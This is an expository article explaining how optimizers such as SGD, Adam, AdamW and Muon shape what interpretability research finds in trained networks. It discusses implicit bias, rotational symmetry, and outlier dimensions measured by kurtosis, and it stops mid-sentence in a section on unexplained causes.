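# How optimizer and regularization choices shape what interpretability finds

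## Why training choices affect what interpretability finds

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents, and how the parts of the network turn those representations into an output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. An algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights step by step on example data. Engineers choose the optimizer, its settings (above all the learning rate) and the regularizers, which keep the network from merely memorizing its examples. These choices make up the training recipe, which is distinct from the network's architecture and its data.

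Interpretability researchers usually study networks that are already trained, and most of those networks were trained in similar ways. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that Adam and its variant AdamW were the optimizers of choice for large AI systems for about a decade. A pattern that recurs across networks may therefore come from the data, the architecture or Adam. Whether Adam is the source became a more practical question in 2024, when a rival optimizer, Muon, appeared. Among the highest-scoring language models whose makers disclose the optimizer, Do and colleagues list only Muon, its variants and AdamW, with the Muon family overrepresented.

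### What researchers look for inside a network

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss rises when that weight increases slightly. Moving every weight a little against its slope lowers the loss, and training repeats this step, with variations, many thousands of times.

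Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector; the running total is called the residual stream. The layers contain neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The numbers computed for a particular input are called activations, while the weights stay the same for every input.

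A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in activation space. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. In a famous example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

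A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, it could represent only one feature per dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, when each feature was usually absent, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference is limited because rare features are seldom active together and a space of many dimensions has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition would explain polysemantic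 neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use it to undo superposition, hoping that each dictionary entry is one feature.

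### How each optimizer computes a step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest rule. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $g_t$ on a random batch of examples and moves the weights $w$ in proportion:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. A weight with a slope of 10 moves ten times as far as a weight with a slope of 1.

Adam largely removes that difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every weight, the first moment $m$ (an average of recent gradients) and the second moment $v$ (an average of their squares):

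$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and every operation acts on each weight separately. Kingma and Ba suggested $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every gradient is multiplied by 100, SGD takes steps 100 times as long, but Adam's steps hardly change because the numerator and denominator grow together. For the same reason, the learning rate is roughly an upper limit on how far any weight can move in one step.

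Without its running averages (both betas zero, $\epsilon$ ignored), Adam divides each gradient by its own absolute value. This leaves only the sign, so every weight moves up or down by exactly $\eta$. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) uses this reduction to sign descent to explain what kind of method Adam is. Sign descent is a simplification, but according to *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), it captures parts of Adam's observed behaviour, such as faster convergence with larger batches.

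Weight decay is a regularizer that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that a weight survives only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. Under SGD one can get the same effect by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this equivalence fails for Adam. The gradient of the penalty passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else. If two weights have the same size but one typically receives gradients a hundred times larger, the penalty pulls that one toward zero about a hundred times more weakly. AdamW takes the shrinking out of the division:

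$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Now both weights lose the same fraction $\eta\lambda$. On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the penalty. Two papers can both report "Adam with weight decay" even though their training methods shrink individual weights by different proportions.

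Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, *Muon*, 2024) works on whole weight matrices. Any gradient matrix $G$ factors as $G = USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly each pair is linked. Muon discards the singular values and steps along $UV^\top$. If $G$ has singular values 10 and 1, SGD changes the matrix ten times as much along the first pair of directions as along the second, while Muon changes it equally along both. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) explains that, in practice, Muon applies this rule to a running sum of gradients and uses a short iterative calculation that brings the nonzero singular values close to one, but not exactly to one.

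Muon trains only the matrices in hidden layers. AdamW trains the token embeddings, the output head and all one-dimensional parameters, so a "Muon-trained" model is partly trained with AdamW. Shi and colleagues name Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples of AdamW-trained models, and DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 as examples of Muon-trained models.

Dropout, another common regularizer, sets a new random selection of activations to zero at each training step, which penalizes any solution that depends on a single unit. It does not change the update rule.

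### Many weight settings fit the same data

These differences matter because the data do not determine the weights. When a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights can fit the examples exactly, as Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues stress in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020). Something other than the loss must therefore determine which setting training reaches.

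The smallest possible case has two weights and one example. The model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the training input is $(1, 2)$, and the target is 5. Any weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit the example perfectly. The loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero, so the output is 0 and the error is −5. The gradient is the error times the input, which is $(-5, -10)$.

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to $(0.5, 1)$. The error has halved, so the next step is half as long and leads to $(0.75, 1.5)$, then $(0.875, 1.75)$, and so on toward $(1, 2)$. The second weight is always twice the first, because the second entry of the gradient is always twice the first.

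Both slopes are negative, so sign descent raises both weights by the same amount at each step until $w + 2w = 5$, at $(5/3, 5/3)$. (With a fixed step of 0.1 they would alternate between 1.6 and 1.7; a shrinking learning rate lets them settle.) Adam itself, with $\epsilon = 0$, does the same on this problem. The second weight's gradient is twice as large at every step, so its $m$ and its $\sqrt{v}$ are both twice as large, and the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is the same for both weights.

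| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (1, 2) | (5/3, 5/3) |
| Output on the training input (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Output on (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |
| Output on (0, 1) | 2 | 1.67 |

Someone reading the weights would report that the second input counts twice as much as the first in the first model, and that the inputs count equally in the second. Both reports are correct. The two models have the same training loss, but they give different outputs on inputs outside the training data, as the lower rows show.

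Other training choices can also change the solution found for this problem. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, Adam divides both weights' steps by nearly the same number, and its path bends back toward $(1, 2)$. Weight decay changes the weights even where the loss is already zero. Gradient descent started at $(5, 0)$, a perfect fit, stays there because the gradient is zero. With a little weight decay, the weights slide along the line of perfect fits until they almost reach $(1, 2)$, the one nearest the origin. Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after fitting its training data, occurs during this kind of slow change. Muon, however, moves in the same direction as gradient descent here, because a matrix with one row has only one nonzero singular value.

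Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, worked out how far this picture generalizes for linear models. In gradient descent, each example contributes a multiple of its own input to the gradient, so training can move the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. Exactly one perfect fit can be reached this way, and it is the one closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance. If training reaches a perfect fit, the learning rate and batch size do not affect which one it reaches, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero.

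Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the best step for a given length. Bernstein and Newhouse show that the optimizers differ in how they measure length. Gradient descent uses ordinary distance, sign descent uses the size of the largest single entry, and the optimizer that takes the $UV^\top$ step uses the largest singular value of a matrix. Steepest descent does not always reach the fit that is smallest by its own measure, although sign descent's fit, $(5/3, 5/3)$, is the perfect fit whose largest weight is smallest. Gunasekar and colleagues found a counterexample with two training examples and three weights. Under another measure of length, steepest descent reached different fits for different learning rates, and even with infinitesimally small steps it missed the fit that was smallest by that measure.

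The theory is simpler for classification. An exponential loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. With small enough steps, steepest descent on this loss turns the weights toward the direction with the widest margin between the classes, measured in the norm that defines the descent, regardless of where the weights started. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, is an exception. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that its starting point and learning rate have a lasting effect on the direction of the weights.

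Adam seems to differ from gradient descent in these linear problems because it treats each weight separately. Vaswani and colleagues proved that Adam reaches the same smallest fit as gradient descent when a full matrix replaces its list of per-weight averages, but this guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary Adam.

Adam can reach a different answer from SGD even when there is only one best answer. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) studies data that take two distinct values, with squared distance as the loss, so the best answer is the mean. SGD converges to the mean, but Adam does so only if the data are symmetric, meaning the two values are equally likely. Adam's error shrinks with larger batches and with $\beta_2$ closer to one, so it may be small in a well-tuned run. Do and colleagues proved a similar failure for Muon on skewed data.

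### Solutions of a different kind

That mathematics concerns models far simpler than a transformer. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, extend the argument to deep networks. They argue that the field borrowed its picture of training from convex optimization, where the loss surface is a single bowl and optimizers differ only in speed. A neural network's loss surface has many low regions. Early in training the weights jump between them, and different optimizers take different jumps. Engineers were reasonably reassured to find that most of these regions give similar loss, but similar loss is weak evidence that the networks work alike internally.

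They also argue that the optimizer limits what a network can learn. The architecture determines which functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training reaches only some of those functions. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but vanishing gradients may prevent them from learning many of these computations.

Their experiments are small. In one, they trained a network with a single hidden layer on three scrambled versions of the MNIST handwritten digits in sequence, once each with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, starting from identical weights. Shampoo multiplies each gradient matrix by correcting matrices on both sides, and without its running averages it reduces to Muon's $UV^\top$ step. The Shampoo network forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its hidden activations occupied fewer dimensions. In another experiment, they trained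 the network on two digit classes at a time. With Adam, it did well only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate. Shampoo preserved some accuracy on the earlier pairs and kept the representations of different digits further apart.

Interpretability researchers would measure properties such as the number of dimensions that activations occupy and the overlap between classes. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, which seems right. Because the Shampoo networks also performed better across the tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the internal difference comes from the optimizer and how much from the better performance. Learning tasks in sequence also differs from ordinary language-model training, where the data are mixed.

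An optimizer can also be designed to produce a chosen property. If its update rule multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's current size, weights near zero barely move. The network then has to rely on the few weights that are already large, which gives a sparse solution that can be pruned with little loss. The evidence for this comes from an earlier method, Power-propagation, which got the same effect by changing how the model is parameterized rather than changing the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own thesis, because if reparameterizing a model can do whatever a change of optimizer does, there may be no need to put the bias in the optimizer. Their practical answer is that anyone can choose how to fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, even though its architecture is already fixed.

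However, Elhage and colleagues point to neurons that respond to the same properties across many networks, which suggests that the data and the task, rather than training choices, determine much of what networks learn. This evidence is stronger the more the networks' training methods differed, since networks that share an optimizer can agree because of it.

### What "artifact" can mean

Calling every finding that comes from the training recipe an artifact conflates three situations that call for different responses.

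An interpretability finding sometimes reflects only the choice of coordinates, which can change without affecting what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues show this for word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, gives an identical model whose individual coordinates look completely different. For example, a rotation can turn the activation $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$, which puts the vector's whole length in one coordinate, and the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Individual coordinates deserve attention where something makes them special, as the nonlinear function does for neurons. Such coordinates are called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues argue that the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis. But Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which ties its steps to the coordinate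 axes. Training with Adam may therefore single out axes that the architecture treats alike. This is one proposed explanation for outlier dimensions, the few coordinates of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest.

In other cases the finding is a real mechanism that forms only under some recipes. The equal weights $(5/3, 5/3)$ are one example, because that model and the other one give different outputs on $(1, 0)$, so no change of coordinates turns one into the other. A circuit that appears under AdamW and never under SGD would be a larger example, and removing it would change the network's behaviour. This is the core case of a recipe-dependent finding, one that weakens, changes or disappears when the recipe changes and the loss stays about the same. The loss has to stay about the same because an internal difference between two models could otherwise simply reflect how well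 each one predicts. For example, Shi and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter Llama model on equal amounts of text and got a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 17.02 with AdamW and 16.04 with Muon, so differences inside those two models could be due to Muon's better performance.

A finding may also come from the analysis tool. A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, with its own optimizer, dictionary size and penalty. A larger dictionary can split one feature into five without any change in the network. The right check is to rerun the analysis with other settings on the same frozen weights, not to retrain the network.

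A finding that depends on the training recipe can still be true of the model in which researchers found it. The model trained with sign descent does weight its two inputs equally, even though the other model does not, but it would be a mistake to conclude that every model that fits the data weights them equally. A claim about one model may be enough for someone auditing that AdamW-trained model. Someone who wants to carry a method over to a Muon-trained model such as Kimi K3, or to state a law about neural networks, needs the finding to hold across training recipes, and more examples from the same recipe will not show that it does.

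## How Adam gives special status to single coordinates

Outlier dimensions are one of the best-tested examples of a finding that depends on the training recipe. They are the same few coordinates whatever the text, and their values can be up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these large values appear in single coordinates. A network may well need a few strong signals, but nothing obvious in the architecture explains why such a signal should be in a single coordinate instead of spread over all of them.

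### Why the axes should not matter

A layer reads the residual stream $x$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies some function $f$, and adds the result back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$, and give the layer the rotated stream $Rx$. It now computes

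$$Rx + RW_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,x) = R\,\big(x + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big) = Rx'$$

The function $f$ receives the same numbers as before, and the layer's output is the old output rotated by $R$. Rotating the token embeddings makes the stream start as $Rx$, and each layer preserves the rotation. Multiplying the output head by $R^\top$ then undoes it. The model makes the same predictions on every input, although every coordinate of its residual stream has changed. Jackson (2023) sets out this symmetry for transformers, matrix by matrix, in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*.

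The rotational symmetry does not extend to the neurons inside a layer, because $f$ acts on each coordinate separately there. Normalization can also break it. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer. Dividing a vector by its length preserves the symmetry, since a rotation doesn't change length. But LayerNorm, a common version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. The symmetry is exact only for a normalization with a single shared scale.

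Every network with an outlier in one coordinate therefore has countless equivalents with the same content spread over all coordinates. If training did not depend on the axes, it would almost never produce a version aligned with them.

### Which optimizers respect the rotation

If two copies of a network differ only by a rotation, and both train on the same data in the same order with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, they remain rotated copies of each other at every step.

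The proof for SGD takes two lines. Write the rotated loss as $L_R(w) = L(R^\top w)$ and start the second copy at $Rw$. By the chain rule its gradient is $Rg$, where $g$ is the gradient of the first copy, so its next position is

$$Rw - \eta Rg = R\,(w - \eta g)$$

which is the first copy's next position, rotated. Momentum sums rotated gradients and weight decay multiplies all the weights by one number, so neither changes the result.

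When a matrix trained with Muon reads from the residual stream, rotating the stream by $R$ turns the matrix's gradient $G$ into $GR^\top$. If $G = USV^\top$, then $GR^\top = US(RV)^\top$. The columns of $RV$ are still perpendicular and of unit length, so this is a valid factorization of the new gradient, and Muon steps along $U(RV)^\top = (UV^\top)R^\top$, which is the old step rotated. The same argument works from the other side for matrices that write to the stream. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the step still rotates exactly with the stream under the short iterative calculation used in practice, because that calculation builds its answer from terms such as $GG^\top G$, and $GG^\top$ does not change when $G$ becomes $GR^\top$.

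Muon's guarantee is narrower than SGD's. It covers rotations of a matrix's rows or columns, including those produced by rotating the residual stream, but not rotations that mix arbitrary entries. AdamW trains the token embeddings and output head, which connect directly to the stream, so the guarantee doesn't cover them either.

Adam's update depends on the choice of axes from the first step. With no earlier gradients to average, that step reduces to sign descent, so if the gradient with respect to two weights is $(3, 1)$, Adam steps along $(1, 1)$ (ignoring the minus sign and $\epsilon$). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the step there, and turn the result back, the step is along $(1, 0)$ instead.

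| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original axes | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient in the turned axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in the turned axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) |
| The same step, turned back | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

SGD moves along $(3, 1)$ in both cases. Adam moves along $(1, 1)$ in one case and $(1, 0)$ in the other, although the loss surface is the same.

Singh proves that no optimizer that applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the gradient is rotation-equivariant. The two-dimensional case shows why. A half turn reverses all signs, so equivariance requires $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, and hence $\phi(0) = 0$. Rotating the gradient $(r, 0)$ by an angle $\theta$ gives $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$, so equivariance also requires $\phi(r\cos\theta) = \phi(r)\cos\theta$ for every angle. Only a straight line through zero satisfies this, which includes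 SGD's rule but excludes the sign function.

Adam's behavior doesn't change under rotations that only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, so it treats coordinates 17 and 5 the same way. If someone swapped the two throughout the initial weights, they would also be swapped in the trained network. Adam does treat the axes differently from the directions between them, but the random starting weights help determine which axis ends up with an outlier.

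To check this in transformers, Singh trained pairs of small models on modular addition. In one model of each pair, Singh applied the same random rotation to the query and key matrices of every attention head. This leaves all attention scores unchanged, so both models started as the same function. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of control pairs, which initially differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Pairs trained with SGD stayed as close together as the controls, as did pairs trained with a modified Adam that divides every weight's step by one shared number. An optimizer can therefore rescale the gradient without breaking the symmetry, as long as it doesn't scale each weight separately.

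### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

A count of "very large" coordinates depends on where one draws the line. Elhage and colleagues proposed kurtosis as a measure that needs no threshold. For the coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of one token's activation vector, with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Fourth powers grow so fast that a single extreme value can dominate the numerator. In a vector with 999 values drawn from a standard normal distribution and one value of 50, the squares average about 3.5 (the 50 alone contributes 2.5), and the fourth powers average about 6,253, almost all of it from the 50. The kurtosis is $6{,}253/3.5^2$, or about 510. A typical rotation of this vector spreads the 50 over all thousand coordinates, at about 1.6 each, and reduces the kurtosis to about 3.

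If the axes have no special status, each feature points in a random direction, which one can generate by drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of normal variables is also normal, so the baseline kurtosis is 3. A higher value therefore indicates a privileged basis. A value of 3 does not rule one out, because a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3 if feature strengths follow a normal distribution, though this is unlikely for features that are usually absent.

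Papers use "kurtosis" for three quantities. Elhage and colleagues compute the formula above for each token and then average. Others report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. He, Noci and colleagues (2024, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*) compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then take the kurtosis of those values without subtracting their mean. This version ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates. The table shows all three for streams with 1,000 coordinates that are standard normal apart from any outlier.

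| Residual stream | Per-token kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis of per-neuron size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A 50 in the same coordinate for every token | about 510 | about 507 | about 510 |
| A 50 in a different coordinate for each token | about 510 | about 507 | about 1 |

A reported kurtosis of 1.2 or 3.0 can thus mean "no outliers" in one paper and something else in another. Kurtosis can also depend on the model's width. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) derive in *From Attention to Activation* that when one coordinate dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a wider model can score higher without being more lopsided in any other sense.

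### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues studied a transformer with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions, and the number grew with depth. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, as it should if the values were large only along the original axes.

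LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of outlier dimensions because it is the one standard operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes. A model that instead used a normalization that divides by the root mean square and has a single learned scale reached the same loss, and its activations were, if anything, slightly heavier-tailed. LayerNorm is therefore not necessary for outlier dimensions, although this experiment does not rule out that it sometimes contributes.

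Limited numerical precision was another possible explanation for the alignment. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might gain from keeping its large signals in separate coordinates. The new normalization should make the model fully rotation-symmetric, so the researchers tested this explanation by rotating the trained weights. Random rotations raised the loss on average, but the increase was tiny compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats and much smaller than the effect of changing the random seed. The trained model therefore did not need the alignment to compute accurately, whatever had caused it.

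Precision might still matter for the gradients during training. To test this, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading and its inverse when writing, while the independent-rotations model used a separate rotation for each read and write. Neither change limits which functions the network can represent, and both models trained about as well as the baseline.

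The residual streams of both models had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. Just after the rotation, in the coordinates that the layers work with, the shared-rotation model had tails about as heavy as the baseline's, while the independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers had moved with the axes of the layers' weight matrices. They became large only when all the layers used the same axes, so no single layer produces most of the effect.

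These results are strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, because if it were true, forcing a network to work in many unrelated bases should have hurt it. The results fit well with Adam being the cause, since Adam computes its running averages in the coordinates in which the weight matrices are written. But Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by eliminating others. All the models in these experiments used the same optimizer, and a mechanism nobody had thought of could have produced the same pattern.

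### Changing the optimizer

The direct test is to train the same architecture with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, such as SGD with momentum. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, the excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a model this small.

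Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, trained on web text. They removed the bias terms, used a normalization with a single scale, and replaced the softmax in attention with softmax-1, a variant that lets a head attend to nothing. RMSProp in the table is essentially Adam without the running average of gradients.

| Optimizer | Training length | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
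|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1× | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 1× | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 8× | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 8× | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 1× | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

Transformers trained using SGD without momentum may lack outliers simply because they learned less, since their perplexity is much worse than that of Adam-trained models. That explanation does not fit SGD with momentum, which reached a better perplexity than Adam, or the TinyStories models, which had the same loss. He et al. also compared Adam and SGD on an image-classification network that the two train at similar speeds, and SGD again produced smaller outliers. However, the SGD language models needed many more steps, so they differ from the Adam models in more than the update rule.

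OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, removes most of that difference by using a rotation, as in the 45-degree example. At the start of training, it draws a random rotation $Q$ for each parameter array and keeps it fixed. At each step, it rotates the gradient, $\bar g = Qg$, uses $\bar g$ to compute Adam's two running averages and the division, and rotates the resulting step back with $Q^\top$ before changing the weights. The optimizer is still adaptive and still treats some axes as special, but those axes no longer line up with the residual stream's coordinates. In the comparison above, the OrthoAdam model trained for the same number of steps as the Adam model and reached nearly the same perplexity, but its kurtosis was 3.0 instead of 140. This is strong evidence that the outliers come from the coordinates in which Adam keeps its averages, not from faster or better training.

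The most striking figure in Kaul and colleagues' summary, a drop in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, needs some unpacking. It refers to the first token of each sequence in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and it compares Adam and ordinary softmax with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together. For all other tokens the drop was from 352 to 3.0. The separate contributions are visible in smaller models:

| Model (130 million parameters) | Change from the standard recipe | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
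|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | both | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | none | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 only | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam only | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | both | 4.2 | 6.9 |

OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers after the first token in the GPT-2 model, but did nothing alone in the Llama 2 model. Even with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 188.4 with LayerNorm, and 380.9 with a separate learned scale for each coordinate but no mean subtraction. This is compatible with the normalization test by Elhage and colleagues. The outliers stayed both when they removed the axis-dependence of LayerNorm but kept Adam, and when Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's link to the coordinates but kept the per-coordinate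 scales. Either source seems to be enough to produce outliers, so only a model without either shows a kurtosis near 3.

The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain this way. With OrthoAdam and a single-scale normalization, replacing softmax-1 with ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 323.0. But attention scores do not change when the stream rotates, so softmax should not favor any axis. Either the random rotations in OrthoAdam do not hide the coordinates completely, or some other part of the setup depends on them, but these figures are not enough to tell which.

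A kurtosis of 3 rules out large values along the axes, but it would not reveal a single dominant direction that points between them. The OrthoAdam model and the SGD model without momentum had quite different residual streams, with largest activations of 43.5 and 13.1, though their kurtosis was nearly the same. Testing whether OrthoAdam removes a dominant direction or only turns it away from the axes would require comparing how much of the activations' variance lies along each direction, including directions between the axes.

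Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier coordinates are an artifact of the optimizer and do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, since the same coordinates are large for every text. This constancy does make it unlikely that they represent a property of particular texts. But a constant value can be useful to a network, as a bias term is, so the outlier values may still have a function.

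### Where Adam benefits from the axes

If rotating Adam's coordinates removes the outliers at little cost, one might expect that Adam gains nothing from the usual coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that this depends on which weights the rotation mixes. Like OrthoAdam, their method rotates the gradient, lets Adam compute a step, and rotates the step back. They compared four scopes:

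- **Output-wise** rotations mix only the weights that lead into the same neuron. They caused no significant harm, and GPT-2 even improved slightly.
- **Input-wise** rotations mix only the weights that leave the same neuron. They slowed training somewhat.
- **Layer-wise** rotations mix all the weights within a layer and did more harm.
- **Global** rotations mix all the weights of the network and did the most. Training slowed by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer.

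The rotations had little effect on a ResNet-50, an image network without attention. As a check on the method, Maes and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with SGD under a global rotation, and its loss curve matched the unrotated one. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did significantly worse when trained with Adam on a randomly rotated loss.

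For a matrix that reads the residual stream, the weights leading into one neuron correspond one to one to the stream's coordinates. An output-wise rotation there hides exactly those coordinates from Adam without harming training. Similarly, the token embeddings were the part of GPT-2 most sensitive to rotation, but the harm became unnoticeable when the rotation mixed only the weights belonging to a single token. Maes and colleagues conjecture that this has to do with word frequency. Common and rare tokens receive very different gradients, and Adam can give each its own step size only if their weights stay separate. Adam's speed thus seems to depend on keeping different tokens and neurons separate, and much less on the axes of the residual stream. This agrees with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose two rotated models trained as well as the baseline. The outliers look like a side effect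 of Adam's coordinates rather than the source of its advantage.

Some rotations help. Maes and colleagues also rotated each layer's weights into the singular directions of its gradient, updating the rotation during training, and GPT-2 trained faster than in the usual coordinates. SOAP, a newer optimizer, runs Adam in a similar learned basis, and He and colleagues found that it produces far smaller outliers.

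The choice of axes can affect what Adam learns as well as how fast it learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied binary classification, where Adam tends to learn curved decision boundaries that are closer to the best possible boundary than gradient descent's are. Even a small rotation of the data could make Adam learn a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's.

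### What remains unexplained

The symmetry argument shows that a rotation-symmetric transformer needs an optimizer like Adam, or something else that depends on the axes, for its outliers to line up with them. It does not explain why Adam produces outliers at all. An outlier dimension needs a few weights to become much larger than the others, and Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models were those acting on the outlier coordinates, such as the ones that write to them from the attention layers. Adam's first step changes every weight by nearly the same amount, so this imbalance must build up over many steps. The independent-rotations model indicates that it builds up across many layers at once, but nobody has derived how.

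He and colleagues offer a partial account, based on how similar the activation vectors of different tokens are. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations for $n$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $\kappa$ be the kurtosis of per-neuron size. Then

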